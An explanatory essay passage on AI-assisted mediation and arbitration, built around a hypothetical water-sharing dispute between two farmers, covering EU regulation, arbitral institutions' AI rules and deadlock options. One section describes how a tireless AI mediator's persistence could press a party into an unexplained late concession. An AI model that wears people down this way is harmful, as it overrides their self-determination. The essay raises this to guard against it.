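The draft is less clear about settlements that a court makes enforceable. EU law lets the parties to a mediation ask for this, and their agreement then has the same effect as a judgment. Whether a procedure has legal effects depends on national law, case by case. If Ana and Ben plan to take their settlement to a court, their mediator might therefore meet the first condition. It still might not meet the second, since a program that calculates equal gains isn't applying any law. The draft also defines ADR as "adjudicating a dispute out of court" and gives mediation as an example, even though mediators don't adjudicate.

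Summaries are another unclear case. Duncan and colleagues treat summarising submissions for a mediator as a lower-risk use of AI, like translation. But a summary of the farm dispute can make either (40, 40) or (70, 20) look natural. The European Commission seems more cautious. In its draft, it places transcribing court hearings outside the high-risk class, but adds that this could change if the system also summarises or selects the key arguments.

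None of these high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the list that includes ADR. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. (Participants in the jersey experiment learned which of the others were AI only afterwards, which may be acceptable in research but not in a real mediation.)

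Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), an ADR body handling a dispute between a consumer and a trader should tell both sides in advance if automated tools will help decide the outcome, and either side should be able to have a qualified person review the outcome. The directive wouldn't cover Ana and Ben, who aren't a consumer and a trader, but they could write both rights into their own agreement.

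### AI in binding decisions

Dispute-resolution bodies have written most of their AI rules for arbitration. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists six that have issued guidelines, including the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators and CIETAC, a Chinese arbitration commission. The American Arbitration Association's guidance requires independent human judgment, checks of AI output against trusted sources, and disclosure to the parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Its competitor JAMS had issued guidelines only for cases about AI systems.

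According to Mayer Brown, the Association's AI arbitrator is the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. A human arbitrator still reviews and issues each award.

The tool had not produced an award by March 2026, four months after its launch, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason is that both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's estimates of the time it saves differ. Its fact sheet (2025) gives 20–25%, while the figures in Bloomberg Government's article, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, imply 40–50%. Neither estimate could have come from actual awards, since there were none by then.

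In mediation Ana can refuse at the very end, but in arbitration she would consent once, before the case began, and would then have to accept the award even if it followed equal gains. A party who loses an arbitration can ask a court to set the award aside, but only on limited grounds. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set an award aside because of overreliance on AI. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* raised the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. Courts have less reason to examine a mediated settlement, because both parties chose it, so it matters more that they understood the method.

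The Association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to produce a non-binding outcome from one party's submission. This lets people try the tool at little risk. But if Ana and Ben both used it before mediation, each would arrive with a forecast based only on their own account.

### Options when the farmers are stuck

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to the method, listened to each other's reasons and rejected every compromise. Even by the less generous of the two standards, Ana loses 40 and Ben loses 20 for each season without a deal. The mediator should therefore look for a smaller agreement they can both accept.

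They could start with whatever both standards allow. Over ten seasons, Ana's rule would put five on her favourite schedule and five on the (40, 40) schedule, while Ben's would put all ten on (40, 40). Both rules therefore include at least five seasons of (40, 40), so the farms could run those first and keep negotiating about the rest. Ana takes the greater risk, because if the talks fail, the farms will have shared the water exactly as Ben wanted.

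A temporary agreement like this needs an end date. If the (40, 40) schedule continued until they agreed on something else, it would become the new fallback. Every schedule better for Ana would then be worse for Ben than doing nothing, so he would have no reason to return to the talks. The agreement should also include a term that neither of them concedes anything about what is fair by accepting it.

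A trial period is most useful when the farmers still doubt a figure. Suppose a trial season shows that Ana's favourite schedule is worth only 80 to her because her soil drains too fast. Equal gains still gives (40, 40), but equal loss now gives (55, 25) instead of (70, 20). The difference between the two standards for Ana falls from 30 to 15, even though neither farmer has changed their mind about which standard is fair.

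The trial also divides water. One season on Ana's favourite schedule and one on (40, 40) is exactly the mix that Ana's standard produces, though it may look balanced. The mix used for the (55, 30) compromise would lie halfway between the two standards.

Ana and Ben could also refer the question to a court or an arbitrator. A court would apply water law, which may not include either of their standards. They could instruct an arbitrator to choose a schedule between (40, 40) and (70, 20), so that each would get at least what the other thinks they deserve.

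If mediation fails, the AI that mediated shouldn't decide the case, because it has read the parties' private messages. Its supplier could start a new copy that has never seen them, which is impossible with a human mediator. But the copy would keep any leaning the model has toward one standard of fairness.

### When persistence becomes pressure

Human mediations usually end when people run out of time, money or energy. An AI mediator doesn't get tired, and another hour costs very little. Hale and Gratch's instructions gave deadlock as a reason to step in but included no criteria for stopping, which a real service needs.

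A concession with no apparent explanation is a warning sign. If Ben has turned down (55, 30) three times and then accepts (58, 28) late on the fourth evening, the mediator should ask him what changed. He may have learned something. If he just wants the argument to end, the mediator should suggest that he wait a few days before signing.

Terms that neither standard supports are a sign of unequal power. Suppose Ben has a loan to repay after the harvest and can't survive a season without water, while Ana can. He might accept (85, 10). But even Ana's standard gives him 20, so it can't justify this deal. The mediator should tell Ben that privately and encourage him to get independent advice. This test won't catch every case, because the same loan could push him from 40 down to 20, which would look like a principled concession.

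This conflicts with self-determination. Ben may understand all of it and still want to sign, because 10 is better than nothing. The mediator has no authority to forbid him to sign, but it doesn't have to draft the contract. The Model Standards require mediators to postpone, withdraw from or end a mediation if necessary when anyone's conduct, including their own, prevents them from following the standards.

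The mediator should also pause if someone claims a right. If Ben has a legal right to some of the water, he would have it without any agreement, so every calculation that starts from (0, 0) is wrong. Both farmers need a lawyer's answer before they continue. Ben may then decide to trade away some of his right, knowing what it is worth. But if a village downstream has a right to drink from the same source, Ana and Ben can't trade away the village's right, even if they are both happy with the terms.

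### A closing note

If the talks end without a full settlement, the mediator should leave the farmers with a short account of where they stand. It should give each standard its best reason and what it awards, and leave out who rejected which offer. Ana's copy could put Ben's standard first, and Ben's copy could put Ana's first. This is Ben's copy, on the assumption that they accepted the five undisputed seasons:

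> You agree on what each schedule is worth to each farm, but not yet on what makes a division fair. Ana believes you should both give up the same amount from the best schedule each of you could have had. Under the (40, 40) schedule, she would give up 60 and Ben 10, whereas her standard gives (70, 20). Ben believes you should both gain the same amount, because neither farm has this water now and neither can get it alone. His standard gives (40, 40). Both principles are reasonable, and no calculation can show which is right. You will run the (40, 40) schedule for the next five seasons, because both standards include at least that many seasons of it. Agreeing to this does not mean either of you has accepted the other's standard. If you have not settled the other five seasons by the end of the third, you will ask an arbitrator you have both chosen to decide.
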